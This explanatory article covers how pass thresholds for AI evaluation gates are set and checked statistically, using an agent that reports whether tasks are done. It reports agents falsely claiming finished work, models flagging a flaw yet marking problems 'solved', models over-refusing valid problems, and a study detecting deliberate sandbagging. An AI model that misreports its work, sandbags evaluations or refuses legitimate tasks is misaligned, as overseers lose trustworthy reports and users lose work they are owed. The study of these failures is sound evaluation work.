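# Setting pass thresholds for AI model evaluations, and the risk of choosing them after seeing the results

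## What an evaluation gate measures and decides

An evaluation gate is a rule that uses evaluation results to decide whether to pass, hold, or reject an AI model. Developers place gates between stages of a model's development, such as between rounds of training or between the last internal test and release. Most gates use a threshold, a number that the model's score must reach or stay under. A gate's quality depends heavily on that number and on whether the people who chose it had already seen the scores.

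*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement-learning post-training (the stage in which developers reward an already trained language model for good outputs), describes a typical gate. It is a fixed set of conditions, written down in advance, that a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) must meet before the team promotes it. The checkpoint must beat the base model by a set margin on at least 500 held-out items, and no more than about 5% of its outputs may break the required format. The response to a failure depends on the condition. If the evaluation used too few items, the team runs a new one. Too many format errors block the checkpoint outright, while unusually low variety in its outputs only triggers a further test.

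Each condition of this kind has the same parts. An item is one test case, and a suite is the full set of items. The system responds to every item, a grader marks the responses, and the marks are combined into a measured rate. A threshold separates acceptable rates from unacceptable ones, which determines the decision. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026), a mathematical study of release gates, describes the usual benchmark verdict as a thresholded average over many items. The average also needs a rule for unclear cases. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) allows the judgment "cannot be determined" alongside pass and fail, and counts it in the denominator, so an unclear response lowers the pass rate.

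### An agent that reports whether a task is done

AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, usually end a task with a report. According to *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), the software in the dominant agent frameworks marks the step complete and starts the next one based on that report alone. A false "done" therefore causes problems in later steps.

Agents often misreport their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review collections of files, in 1,140 runs. In 67.9% of the runs, the agent did not open every file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its final response either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. The errors also tend to overstate how much the agent completed. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared coding agents' closing reports with the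 record of what they had done. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure was wrong.

Suppose, then, that a developer wants a gate for an agent that reports whether a task is done. Each item gives the agent a task description and a workspace in a fixed state. The agent may read the files and run the tests, and must then report "done" or "not done". The suite has 400 items:

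- 200 are trap items, test cases built to invite a specific wrong response. The workspace looks finished, but one requirement remains unmet.
- 200 are honest positives, genuine cases in which the affirmative answer is correct. Here the work meets every requirement.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a real case that would make a good trap. The task required newly created, rebuilt and recovered tables to have the same database indexes. Two tests passed and the agent reported that all tasks were complete, but for tables with a certain kind of key, the code stopped before it reached the indexes.

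The fixed workspace is a simplification. When an agent does the work itself, whether "done" is true changes from run to run, so evaluators have to score the work and the report separately. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this for agents in simulated houses in *Done, But Not Sure*. Two models achieved the required state in almost the same share of episodes, 40.4% and 39.9%, but the shares that also ended in a correct report were 37.1% and 17.4%. The second model often ran out of steps without reporting anything. In the running example, a missing report counts as "not done".

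To pass the developer's gate, the agent must report "done" on at most 5% of the traps and at least 90% of the honest positives. Both figures are provisional, since nothing so far supports choosing 5% over 2%.

### Trap rate and honest-positive rate

The two conditions use two measured rates:

trap rate = (traps on which the system gives the invited wrong response) ÷ (all traps)

honest-positive rate = (honest positives on which the system gives the correct affirmative answer) ÷ (all honest positives)

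An agent that reports "done" on 9 of the 200 traps and 184 of the 200 honest positives has a trap rate of 4.5% and an honest-positive rate of 92%, so it passes. If it reports "done" on 11 traps, its trap rate is 5.5% and it fails, however well it does on the honest positives. Each trap changes the rate by half a percentage point, so "at most 5%" means reporting "done" on at most ten traps. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of screening for genome design, makes a similar point about its own false-positive rate, which can be exactly 1% on 100 harmless sequences but not on 362.

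"Trap rate" and "honest-positive rate" are not standard names. In statistics, with "done" as the positive answer, the trap rate is the false-positive rate measured on traps, and the honest-positive rate is the true-positive rate, also called recall or sensitivity. Traps are harder than the average unfinished task, so a trap rate of 5% does not mean that the agent misreports 5% of unfinished tasks in everyday use. It also does not mean that 5% of its "done" reports are false. For example, if only 100 of 1,000 tasks were finished, an agent with a 5% false-positive rate and a 90% true-positive rate on those tasks would give 45 false "done" reports and 90 true ones.

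The two rates have to be used together because either one alone is trivial to satisfy. An agent that always reports "not done" has a trap rate of 0, the best possible, but its honest-positive rate is also 0. An agent that always reports "done" scores 100% on both. One that ignores the task and reports "done" at random with probability *p* has an expected rate of *p* on both.

A model that refuses everything scores a perfect 0% on SORRY-Bench, which measures compliance with harmful requests. *PsychoSafe* (2026) notes that the benchmark's creators therefore recommend pairing it with a test of excessive caution. XSTest, which *PsychoSafe* uses, covers both problems with 250 safe prompts that look unsafe and 200 unsafe ones. Systems can also be too strict without rejecting everything. *RAILS* (2026) tested nine language models as judges of agents' reports on their own work. The four judges that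 never cleared a defective report cleared only 41.7% to 50% of the legitimate work. Every judge that cleared more than 70% of the legitimate work also cleared between 43.3% and 96.7% of the defective reports.

The two rates have separate marks because a single combined number can give the same score to systems that make different errors. Plain accuracy also depends on the mix of items. In a suite with five honest positives for every trap, the always-yes system is right 83% of the time. Youden's J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, avoids that fault and gives 0 to both constant systems. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (2026) uses J to test which of 13 automated checks separate good builds from bad ones at all, but warns against using it to choose where a gate should operate, because it gives a point of either rate the same weight. An agent with a false-positive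 rate of 5% and a true-positive rate of 90% has a J of 85 points, and so does an agent with rates of 15% and 100%, which reports 30 of the 200 unfinished tasks as done.

### How evaluators build traps

Most of the work in a trap item goes into making sure that the wrong response really is wrong, and that a careful system could have avoided it. One method starts from a sound problem and changes a single detail. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, built 67 traps in this way, each from a different textbook problem, so that the usual method of solution no longer applied. A language model proposed 62 of them. Every trap then had to pass several checks:

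- It has exactly one defensible answer.
- The answer that the usual method now gives lies far from the right one (13% to 880% away, against a grading tolerance of 5%), so the grader can always see a fall.
- The text states everything needed, and a strong model, reasoning carefully, recovers the right answer.
- A human reviewer confirms the physics.

Ran and colleagues acknowledge that the third check biases the results in favor of the strongest models, because it discards any trap that the strong model cannot solve. They also keep each original problem as a control and count a trap failure only when the same model solved the original. By this measure, the failure rate ranged from 36% for the weakest of nine model configurations to 3% for the strongest.

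Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It as Solved*, built the control into the test suite by pairing each flawed problem with a valid one. In the flawed version of each of their 30 pairs of mechanics problems, one changed value or assumption makes the described state impossible, such as a beam carrying more than its collapse load. Two independent numerical methods had to agree to one part in a million on every graded answer, and no alternative reading of the wording could shift an answer by more than a third of the grading tolerance. The valid problems show whether a model also rejects problems it should solve. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 of the 30 flawed problems but also 14 of the 30 valid ones, each time saying the calculation was too hard to do by hand, so its rejections were not evidence that it had noticed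 the flaws.

Other traps come from existing material. *RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) labels 796 places in 26 deliberately insecure Python programs, of which 676 are real vulnerabilities and 120 are traps, meaning code that looks dangerous but is safe. In one trap, a login function passes user input to a database query, which looks like a classic injection flaw, but the library automatically neutralises the input. The affirmative answer here is "vulnerable", so a scanner that flags the function is wrong. Existing material is closer to real use than an altered textbook problem, but its labels rest on human review. The *RealVuln* reviewers also sell one of the scanners they ranked, a conflict of interest that they disclose and try to offset by publishing every label.

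A correct trap can still be useless. Singh (2026), in *DreamBench-SWE*, wrote traps that coding agents should be able to avoid only by using memory from earlier sessions. In two of the ten classes, agents without any memory did too well for a memory system to show enough of an advantage. In the running example, the equivalent fault among the 200 traps would be work so obviously unfinished that no agent reports it as done. Such items lower every system's trap rate while giving the developer no information.

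The builder must also decide what counts as a failure. Three recent models in Yang and Wang's study failed to reject the flawed problem in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of the 12, the model pointed out the flaw, solved a corrected problem, and still gave the status "solved". Software that reads only the status field would miss the warning that an engineer would see in the full reply. In Smyth and colleagues' study, the failure rate among incomplete runs is 52.8% if only explicit false claims of a full review count, and 80.4% if silence about the gap counts too. The running example counts only the reported status, because the next piece of software acts on it.

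The permitted answers also affect both rates. When Yang and Wang replaced the option "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected all 30 flawed problems, up from 9, but solved 19 valid problems, down from 24. The measured rates therefore apply only to the combination of model, prompt and reply format that the gate tested.

### Cutoff and pass mark

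"Threshold" can mean either a cutoff or a pass mark. A cutoff turns a continuous score on one item into a yes or no. A pass mark is the rate across the whole suite that the system must reach or stay under.

Suppose the agent computes a score between 0 and 1 for how complete the work looks, and reports "done" at or above a cutoff of 0.8. If the developer raises the cutoff to 0.9, some reports change from "done" to "not done" on both traps and honest positives, so both rates fall or stay the same. The 5% and the 90% are pass marks. Moving the first from 5% to 6% affects only which agents pass and leaves every report unchanged.

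*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses separate symbols for a system's confidence cutoff and the accuracy promised to its users. The system acts alone when its confidence in an answer reaches the cutoff τ, and hands every other case to a person. The promise, α, is the minimum share of correct answers among those the system accepts. A high τ does not by itself secure α, since the system can be confident and wrong, so somebody has to measure the share of accepted answers that are correct.

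### Errors about items and errors about systems

The agent judges tasks, and the gate judges the agent. Either can err in two directions:

| | Wrong "yes" | Wrong "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, about a task | Reports unfinished work as done (raises the trap rate) | Reports finished work as not done (lowers the honest-positive rate) |
| Gate, about an agent | False clearance: passes an agent that does not meet the real requirement | False rejection: fails an agent that does meet it |

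The phrase "false positive" is best avoided because it could describe either entry in the first column. The rows are also less closely related than they look. An agent can fall into nine of the 200 traps and still correctly pass the gate, if the real requirement allows that failure rate. Another can avoid all 200 and still be a false clearance, because the test items don't resemble the tasks it fails in use or because it was lucky in the sample.

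The real requirement determines the lower row, and it is not part of the test suite. Pollanen treats "acceptable" as a property of the candidate model that the tests detect only imperfectly. For the reporting agent, the requirement might be that, over a year of ordinary work, it reports fewer than one in a hundred unfinished tasks as done. The 5% threshold on traps is a proxy for that requirement.

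Pollanen also observes that the common convention of requiring an agent to pass every test guards against false clearance but not against false rejection. Neither error shows up in the suite's own results. A wrongly rejected agent usually goes back for repairs it did not need, and nobody learns how it would have performed in use. A wrongly cleared agent leaves a record that looks correct, as Bhardwaj and colleagues note of faulty checkers in general, so nothing in the record prompts anyone to check it again.

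## Where the number comes from

The 5% and 90% thresholds in the running example still need justification. A developer can justify a threshold in four ways: by working back from the harm it can tolerate, by taking a quantile of a reference group's results, by requiring the new system to be no worse than the current one, or by asking experts what a barely acceptable system would score. These methods can give quite different thresholds for the same suite.

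### A tolerable rate of harm

The most direct way to set a threshold is to start from how people will use the system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that an organisation may accept a higher failure rate where the potential harm is minor, so the same failure can justify very different controls in two deployments. A threshold set this way applies to a model in a particular use.

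Suppose that the reporting agent handles 10,000 tasks a day, and that the developer assumes the following:

- When the agent reports, 9,000 of the tasks are finished and 1,000 are not.
- Of the unfinished tasks, 200 (2% of all tasks) look finished in the way the traps do, and the agent misreports them at the same rate as the traps in the suite.
- The other 800 are plainly unfinished, and the agent never misreports them.

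The real requirement was that the agent report fewer than one in a hundred unfinished tasks as done, which here means fewer than ten a day. All of these errors fall on the 200 trap-like tasks, so the trap rate has to stay below 10 ÷ 200, or 5%. In general:

highest tolerable trap rate = tolerable false "done" reports per day ÷ trap-like tasks per day

"One in a hundred" also needs a reason, which can come from costs. Let *r* be the cost of having a person check one report, and *D* the cost of a false "done" that nobody catches. If the developer relies on the agent, people check only the "not done" reports instead of all of them. This saves *r* on every "done" report and loses *D* on every false "done".

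Let *g* be the share of tasks that are finished, *s* the share that are trap-like, *h* the honest-positive rate and *t* the trap rate. Per task, the agent gives *gh* + *st* "done" reports on average, of which *st* are false. Relying on it pays as long as

*r*(*gh* + *st*) ≥ *Dst*, which rearranges to *t* ≤ *rgh* ÷ [*s*(*D* − *r*)].

If a check costs $1, a false "done" costs $800, and the honest-positive rate is 90%, the limit on the trap rate is 0.81 ÷ (0.02 × 799), or 5.1%. At a trap rate of 5%, the agent gives 8,110 "done" reports a day, which saves $8,110, and ten of them are false, which costs $8,000. One more false report a day would turn the $110 gain into a loss. If a false "done" cost $2,000 instead, the limit would be 2.0%, so the choice between 5% and 2% depends on the cost of an error. The same inequality also supports the other mark, since at a trap rate of 5% the agent has to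 recognise at least 88.8% of the finished tasks to break even.

The break-even rate from the cost rule doesn't depend on the number of tasks, but the rate set by a fixed daily repair limit does. If the volume doubles to 20,000 tasks and the staff can still repair only ten false reports a day, the highest tolerable trap rate falls to 2.5%, while the break-even rate stays at 5.1%. The developer should use the lower of the two rates.

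This method's weak point is its inputs, especially the share of trap-like tasks. The limit of ten errors would allow a trap rate of 2% if 500 tasks a day were trap-like, but 20% if only 50 were. A developer can estimate this share by having people check a random sample of past tasks, but not from the suite itself. The assumption about the 800 plainly unfinished tasks matters too. If the agent misreported just 0.5% of them, that would account for four of the ten allowed errors and lower the mark to 3%.

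The rule also treats every false report as equally harmful, which is wrong if later work builds on earlier errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a conceptual model in which the expected harm of an unreviewed action rises with the share of actions that nobody reviews. The cheapest policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed when the basic harm per action is a third of the cost of a review, and 8% when that harm is four fifths of the cost. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates from data, but they suggest that a constant *D* makes the tolerable error rate look too high.

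The inputs are even more uncertain for rare and severe harms. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the expected harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks by separating the harm that AI adds from the harm that would occur anyway, then estimating how much each way of releasing a model limits exposure. In its June 2026 calibration, internal use was the only option clearly within the acceptable range for the most advanced models. The paper presents the structure of this estimate as its main result and says that better-grounded estimates should replace its current figures.

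The consequences of error also determine how sure the developer must be before it releases a system. *D* is the severity of the agent's error about a task, whereas *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers the severity of the gate's error about a system. If deploying an unsafe model is *L* times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the developer should deploy only when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to *L*. A regulator who sets *L* at 100 and starts from even odds needs test results that reduce the odds a hundredfold. By the paper's calculation, this takes at least 915 trials without a failure if the harm rate in question is one in 100, and 92,097 if it is one in 10,000.

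### A quantile of a reference group

Many developers have no usable estimate of harm, but they do have results from other systems. They can then set the mark by comparison, in four steps:

1. **Choose the reference group.** Suppose the developer picks 20 agents that customers already use for the same kind of task.
2. **Score it.** Each agent takes the same 200 traps, with the same prompt and reply format as the candidate.
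3. **Choose the quantile.** The developer wants the candidate to match the best quarter of the group. For trap rates, that is the 0.25 quantile.
4. **Fix the value.** In ascending order, the trap rates begin 2.0%, 2.5%, 3.0%, 3.5%, 4.5% and 5.0%. Five of the 20 agents score 4.5% or less, so 4.5% becomes the pass mark. Some formulas would interpolate between 4.5% and 5.0%, but with 200 traps any mark in that gap admits the same agents. The developer records the value with the list of agents and the date.

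The first and third steps involve judgment, and the other two are mostly arithmetic. If the developer had asked only for the better half of the group, the mark might have been 7.5%. A different sample of 20 agents would also give a somewhat different value, and the next section gives the size of this error.

The quantile in this example is taken over suite rates, one per agent, and gives a pass mark. A quantile taken over item scores gives a cutoff instead. For the agent that computes a completeness score, the developer could set the cutoff at the 0.95 quantile of its scores on the 200 traps, so that only ten traps reach it. The agent's trap rate on those items is then 5% by construction, so it is guaranteed to pass a 5% mark on them. Its honest-positive rate at that cutoff is still informative, and so is its trap rate on new items. "We set the threshold at the 95th percentile" could describe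 either procedure, so a developer should state what the percentile is taken over.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used a quantile across models to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately behaves differently during an evaluation. Their test statistic, *l*<sub>z</sub>, is low when a model's answers form an improbable pattern for its overall ability, such as failing easy items and passing hard ones. They computed it for 171 models with no instruction to sandbag, on 196 items from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. They set the flagging threshold at the 10th percentile, which was −0.87. About 17 of the 171 models lie at or below that value, so the false-positive rate is 10% by construction.

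At this setting, the test flagged 90% of the runs in which a prompt told the model to be extra cautious in its weakest category of harm, and 97% of those in which a trigger phrase switched the caution on. It flagged only 35% of the runs in which the caution applied to every item. The setting fixed the rate of false alarms, but the rate of missed sandbagging still depended on the kind of sandbagging.

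Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the 10% "a policy choice" about how many genuine models an auditor would needlessly re-examine. That is a reasonable way to choose a quantile when flagged models are only re-examined, but a gate that rejected one in ten good models outright would need a stronger reason. The 10% applies to the models used to set the threshold, and a new genuine model has the same chance of being flagged only if it comes from a similar population.

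### Hard cases for the reference group

Even when calculated correctly, a quantile threshold can pass a useless agent if every reference agent is bad. If the 20 agents had trap rates between 30% and 80%, a candidate could match the best quarter while reporting a third of the traps as done.

In *Equity Strategy Backtesting*, Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin (2026) describe a grade from 0 to 100 that their company, Minerva, uses on its platform for trading strategies tested on past prices. A strategy scores 80 or more only if it passes five tests with fixed thresholds. Below 80, the grade reflects its rank among 355,214 strategies that failed at least one test. Of 516 strategies that were each the best result of a user's search, 88% scored at least 50, which puts them above roughly 62% of the failures, but only one passed all five tests. If the pass mark had been a percentile of the failed strategies,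 most of the 516 could have passed. The fixed tests also need outside evidence, because the grade had no significant relation to later results in a preregistered trial on unseen market data.

A second problem is that the mark can move when the developer updates the group. Suppose that after three months it replaces the five worst of its 20 agents with five new ones, which have trap rates between 1.0% and 2.5%. The best-quarter mark could then drop from 4.5% to 2.0%, and an agent with an unchanged trap rate of 4% would pass in January and fail in April. Adding cheaper and weaker agents can loosen the mark. Neither change is related to how much harm a false "done" causes.

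An update still makes sense when the old group no longer resembles the available systems, but the developer should treat it as a new threshold. Santoni and colleagues freeze their reference quantiles, give each update a version number, and compare grades only within a version. Because they store the raw scores, they can recompute old grades on the new scale. Updating the quantiles can turn a fail into a pass in a gate that uses the quantile as its pass mark, but not in their system, because its verdicts come from the fixed tests.

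Models in the group may also be related to the candidate. Of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected, 36 belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. Related models tend to behave alike, so these 36 carry less information than 36 unrelated models would. When the researchers compared 8,911 pairs of models, a 40-item test failed to separate 41 pairs on any benchmark. Of those 41, 24 were versions or sizes of a model from the same vendor, although most of the 8,911 pairs combined models from different vendors.

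A shared base model can also hide a fault. Suppose that 12 of the 20 reference agents use the same base model as the candidate, and that this model tends to overlook missing database indexes. The fault raises the trap rates of all 12, which can loosen the mark. The candidate then looks normal because those agents fail in the same way. The developer can compute the quantile with and without the 12 agents. If the two values differ much, the mark depends on which base models the reference agents use.

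All three cases are limited in the same way, because a quantile measures how unusual a result is, not whether it is acceptable. Defenders of relative marks can reply that the alternative is often an invented number. Without a harm model, a developer cannot say whether 5% is tolerable, but it can find out whether a candidate does worse than most agents in use, and doing worse is a sound reason to look more closely.

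The reply is right about ranking systems and deciding which to examine first. It is less convincing for release decisions, because somebody still has to justify passing the best quarter rather than the best half, probably by appealing to how much harm errors would do. A relative threshold is easier to defend if the reference group has a track record. Matching the 20 agents is some evidence that a system is acceptable if those agents have worked for a year without causing more damage than their users would accept, but not if they were just the easiest to test.

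### No regression from the current version

A developer that already has a version in use can require the new one to do at least as well. If the current agent reports "done" on 12 of the 200 traps, the new one may do so on at most 12. Users already face the current rate, so a release that does not raise it should not leave them worse off. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) mentions a similar basis for thresholds on dangerous capabilities, in which the developer asks whether a model goes beyond what attackers can already do without it.

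The rule needs a margin because two equally good versions rarely get exactly the same score. *agent-risk* (2026), which assesses changes to AI agents, uses a margin of three percentage points to compare estimates of the probability of harm from replayed logs and live runs. The estimates were 3.9% from the logs and 3.0% from the live runs, so they counted as equivalent. The margin is wide for rates this low, because the live rate could nearly double and the change would still fall within it.

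Margins also add up across releases. If each release may be one percentage point worse than the last, a trap rate of 6% can reach 11% after five releases, even though each one passed. The developer can prevent this by comparing every candidate with one fixed version as well as with its predecessor.

A no-regression rule also allows whatever was wrong with the current version to continue, including a trap rate that was never tolerable. It doesn't account for growth in use either, and the same rate on twice as many tasks causes twice as many errors. If the team collected the traps from the current agent's own mistakes, that agent does badly on them by construction, and almost any replacement will look like an improvement.

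### Judging a barely acceptable system

Test designers have long had to decide how many correct answers should earn a licence or a diploma. One common approach is the Angoff method, which the American psychometrician William Angoff described in 1971. A panel of experts imagines a candidate who is only just good enough. For each question, every expert estimates the probability that this candidate would answer correctly. The sum of an expert's estimates is that expert's passing score, and the average of these scores across the panel becomes the pass mark.

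For the reporting agent, the experts would estimate the probability that a barely acceptable agent falls into each trap. One expert might give 1% for each of 120 traps where a failing test is easy to find, 4% for each of 60 where the missing requirement appears only in the task description, and 17% for each of the 20 hardest. That adds up to 1.2 + 2.4 + 3.4, or 7 traps. If the five members of the panel arrive at 4, 6, 7, 8 and 15 traps, the average is 8 out of 200, so the pass mark is 4%.

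The method requires the experts to look at every item, which often exposes faulty ones. Its weakness is that they must also imagine a barely acceptable candidate. Experienced nurses have worked with barely competent colleagues, but few people have a comparable picture of a barely acceptable agent, and models sometimes fail at tasks that are easy for people. For example, the models that Yang and Wang tested pointed out a flaw and still gave the status "solved", which few panels would have predicted. The spread in the example, from 4 traps to 15, shows how much the threshold can depend on who sits on the panel. Panels often discuss their estimates and revise them after seeing real results, which can bring the estimates closer together, but a threshold revised after seeing the candidate's own results is no longer prespecified.

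The contrasting-groups method replaces the imagined candidate with real ones. Experts sort existing systems into acceptable and unacceptable, using evidence other than the suite, such as records of how the systems performed in use. Both groups then take the suite, and the developer places the mark where it best separates them. For example, with 12 agents in each group, a mark of 4.5% might reject two acceptable agents and clear one unacceptable one, while a mark of 3.5% rejects four acceptable agents and clears no unacceptable ones. If all errors count equally, 4.5% is better, with three errors against four. If a false clearance counts five times as much as a false rejection, 3.5% is better, with a weighted total of 4 against 7.

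Unlike a plain quantile, this method includes a judgment about which results are acceptable. But it requires enough systems with a known record, and a developer of a new kind of agent may have none. The experts' sorting must also be independent of the suite. If they called an agent unacceptable because it had failed similar traps, the method would only reproduce their earlier threshold. Clear successes and failures are the easiest systems to sort, but they give little information about where the threshold between them should be.

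Thresholds for dangerous capabilities usually rest on less formal expert judgment. Gekker and colleagues consider an employee who might use AI to attack critical infrastructure. One possible threshold they derive is that the system can write malicious code and move through the network in a way that standard security tools would probably miss. They want a capability threshold to be reasonably easy to measure and to correspond closely to the threat, and they want experts to be able to agree on whether a result exceeds it. Disagreement about the level should come out while the evaluation is being designed, because a dispute during the final assessment does far more damage, so they prefer thresholds on measured capability to thresholds on risk itself. Evaluators still have to estimate the harm, but they do it earlier, when there is time to argue about it.

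### Safety buffers and engineering choices

Whichever method supplies the limit, the developer may set a pass mark stricter than the limit, leaving a buffer for sampling error and for changes between the test and the use. If the developer expects the trap-like tasks to rise from 200 to 300 a day within a year, it needs a pass mark of 3.3% now to stay within the limit of ten errors a day.

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities need to set the threshold below the dangerous level because a model can improve between tests. If the relevant score doubles every six months and they test every three months, it can grow by a factor of 1.41 before the next test. They should therefore act once it reaches 71% of the dangerous level. The threshold has to be lower still if their prompts and tools bring out only part of what the model can do.

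A buffer reduces false clearances but increases false rejections, and the effects of several buffers compound. A developer that halves a 5% mark for each of three separate worries ends up at 0.6%, which allows one failure in 200 traps. Tying each buffer to a stated change or error is better because others can then check its size. The developer in the running example keeps the mark at 5% for now, with no buffer.

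Some thresholds have no derivation, which is harmless if the exact value hardly matters. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) studies a neural network that predicts the motion of two colliding objects. Apart from its scientific measures, the paper uses an "engineering eligibility gate" that rejects a run if its numbers are not finite or exceed a million. The objects stay within about five units of the centre of the arena, so a limit of 100,000 would have worked just as well.

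In other cases the threshold's value could affect the result, so researchers have to check whether it does. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined whether safety benchmark scores respond more to an item's meaning than to its wording or format in *Auditing the Audit*. They divided the score change from editing the meaning by the score change from editing the wording or format. When the second change is close to zero, the ratio becomes very large. In one case, a change of 0.012 produced a ratio of 85. So they accept a ratio only if the change from editing the wording or format is at least 0.02.

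Li and colleagues state under the heading "Threshold Honesty" that their threshold of 0.02 is an engineering choice, well below the 0.07 that two standard errors would give for 200 items. They reclassified their ten combinations of model and benchmark with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.05 and got the same results. A threshold of 0.1 would have changed some of the results, according to their figures. They add that a fuller treatment would derive each threshold from the sensitivity that users of the evidence need.

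The same check works for the reporting agent. An agent with a trap rate of 1% passes at every mark derived above, and one with a rate of 15% fails at all of them, so in either case the developer doesn't need to settle which method is right. The choice of method does decide the result for the agent from the previous section, which has a trap rate of 4.5%. It passes under the cost rule and the best-quarter rule, but fails the Angoff mark of 4% and the cost-weighted contrasting-groups mark of 3.5%.

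## How accurately a threshold can be set and a pass judged

Both numbers in such a comparison are estimates. The best-quarter mark came from only 20 reference agents, and the agent's 4.5% came from only 200 traps. A different set of agents or traps would have given different numbers. As long as the developer fixes its rule in advance, standard statistical methods can estimate the likely size of both errors.

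### Setting a cutoff from a sample of scores

Suppose again that the agent computes a completeness score and reports "done" at or above a cutoff. The developer has the agent's scores on 200 traps and wants at most 5% of future traps to reach the cutoff. To set the cutoff from these scores, the developer has to assume that the 200 scores and any new score are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This is reasonable if old and new traps come at random from the same source and the agent stays the same, but wrong if the new traps are harder or the developer has since trained the agent on the old ones.

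With *n* exchangeable scores and a tolerated share α, the developer sets the cutoff at the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 200 scores and an α of 5%, 201 × 0.95 is 190.95, so the cutoff is the 191st smallest score. A new trap's score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined order. Leaving ties aside, it exceeds the cutoff only in the top ten places, so the chance is 10 ÷ 201, or 4.98%. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that this chance never exceeds α, whatever the number of scores and however they are distributed. Without the 1 added to *n*, the cutoff would be the 190th score, which new traps exceed 5.5% of the time.

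The 4.98% is an average over all the samples of 200 traps that the developer could have drawn, but the developer has only one sample. Conformal prediction, which derives error guarantees from this kind of ranking, has worked out how much the result varies from sample to sample. If the cutoff is the *k*-th smallest of *n* scores, the share of future scores below it follows a Beta(*k*, *n* + 1 − *k*) distribution. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), its variance is α(1 − α) ÷ (*n* + 2), which for 200 traps gives a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The true share of future traps above the cutoff lies between 2.7% and 7.7% in nine samples out of ten, and it is more than 5% in 45% of samples. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) also distinguishes the mean of the Beta distribution, which is all the usual guarantee controls, from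 its lower tail, which determines how often a developer draws an unlucky sample.

Halving the spread takes four times as many scores. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests that about 1,000 scores are enough for most purposes. In this example, 1,000 would reduce the standard deviation to 0.7 points.

The error is much larger for the 20 reference agents. The developer took the fifth-lowest trap rate, 4.5%, as the mark for the best quarter. If the 20 are a random sample of a wider population of agents, the share of that population at or below the mark follows a Beta(5, 16) distribution. In nine samples out of ten, that share is between 10% and 40%. The 93% confidence interval for the population's true 0.25 quantile runs from the second-lowest to the ninth-lowest of the 20 rates, which are 2.5% and 7.5% in the example.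 The gap between the developer's mark and the Angoff panel's 4% is well within this error.

### Tolerance limits

A developer that cannot accept a 45% chance of a cutoff that is too lenient can use a tolerance limit, which adds a confidence level to the quantile. For example, it can require that at least 95% of future scores lie below the cutoff, with 95% confidence. The simplest way is to set the cutoff at the highest of 59 scores. The highest score lies below the true 95th percentile only if all 59 do, which has a probability of 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or 4.8%. With 58 scores, the probability is 5.1%, which is just over the 5% allowed.

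The American statistician Samuel Wilks introduced this method in 1941, and engineers use it where each measurement is expensive. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) lists the sample sizes the method requires: 59 for the 95th percentile with 95% confidence, 299 for the 99th percentile with 95% confidence, and 459 for the 99th percentile with 99% confidence.

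With 200 scores, the developer can set the cutoff below the maximum. A binomial sum shows that the 196th smallest score is high enough. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) points out that such limits tend to be stricter than necessary because they must be set at one of the observed scores. Here the 196th gives 97.4% confidence and the 195th gives 93.8%. On average only 2.5% of future traps exceed the higher cutoff, but more honest positives fall below it.

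*Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) checked the rule of 59 by simulation. The highest value exceeded the true 95th percentile in about 940 of 1,000 samples of 59 values, compared with an expected 952 and a standard deviation of 6.8. The paper warns that up to 5% of future values can exceed even a valid limit, and that the method doesn't show by how much.

### Extreme quantiles

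A finite sample also limits which false-positive rates the developer can choose. With 100 negatives (harmless cases), the rate moves in steps of one percentage point. *BioFirewall*'s larger test has 362 harmless sequences, so the steps are 0.276 points, and a threshold set for a 1% rate has to wrongly flag either three sequences (0.829%) or four (1.105%). *BioFirewall* uses the closer value, 1.105%, and reports a true-positive rate of 72% there, compared with 71% at 0.829%.

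The threshold is less stable than the small difference between those two results suggests, because it depends on the scores of about four sequences. The 95% confidence interval for the 72% runs from 43% to 89%. A second classifier, which the researchers trained to ignore overall amino-acid composition, had a true-positive rate of 54%, with an interval from 2% to 91%. They calculated that interval by resampling the data many times and resetting the threshold each time, so it includes the error in the threshold itself.

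The running example has the same problem above the 95th percentile. For a tolerated share of 1%, the cutoff is the second-highest of the 200 scores. The true share of future traps above that cutoff averages 1.0%, but it falls between 0.18% and 2.35% in nine samples out of ten. For a tolerated share of 0.1%, the cutoff would be the 201st smallest of 200 scores, which does not exist. Ding and colleagues treat the threshold as infinite in this case, so the agent would never report "done". A finite cutoff for a 0.1% share requires at least 999 scores.

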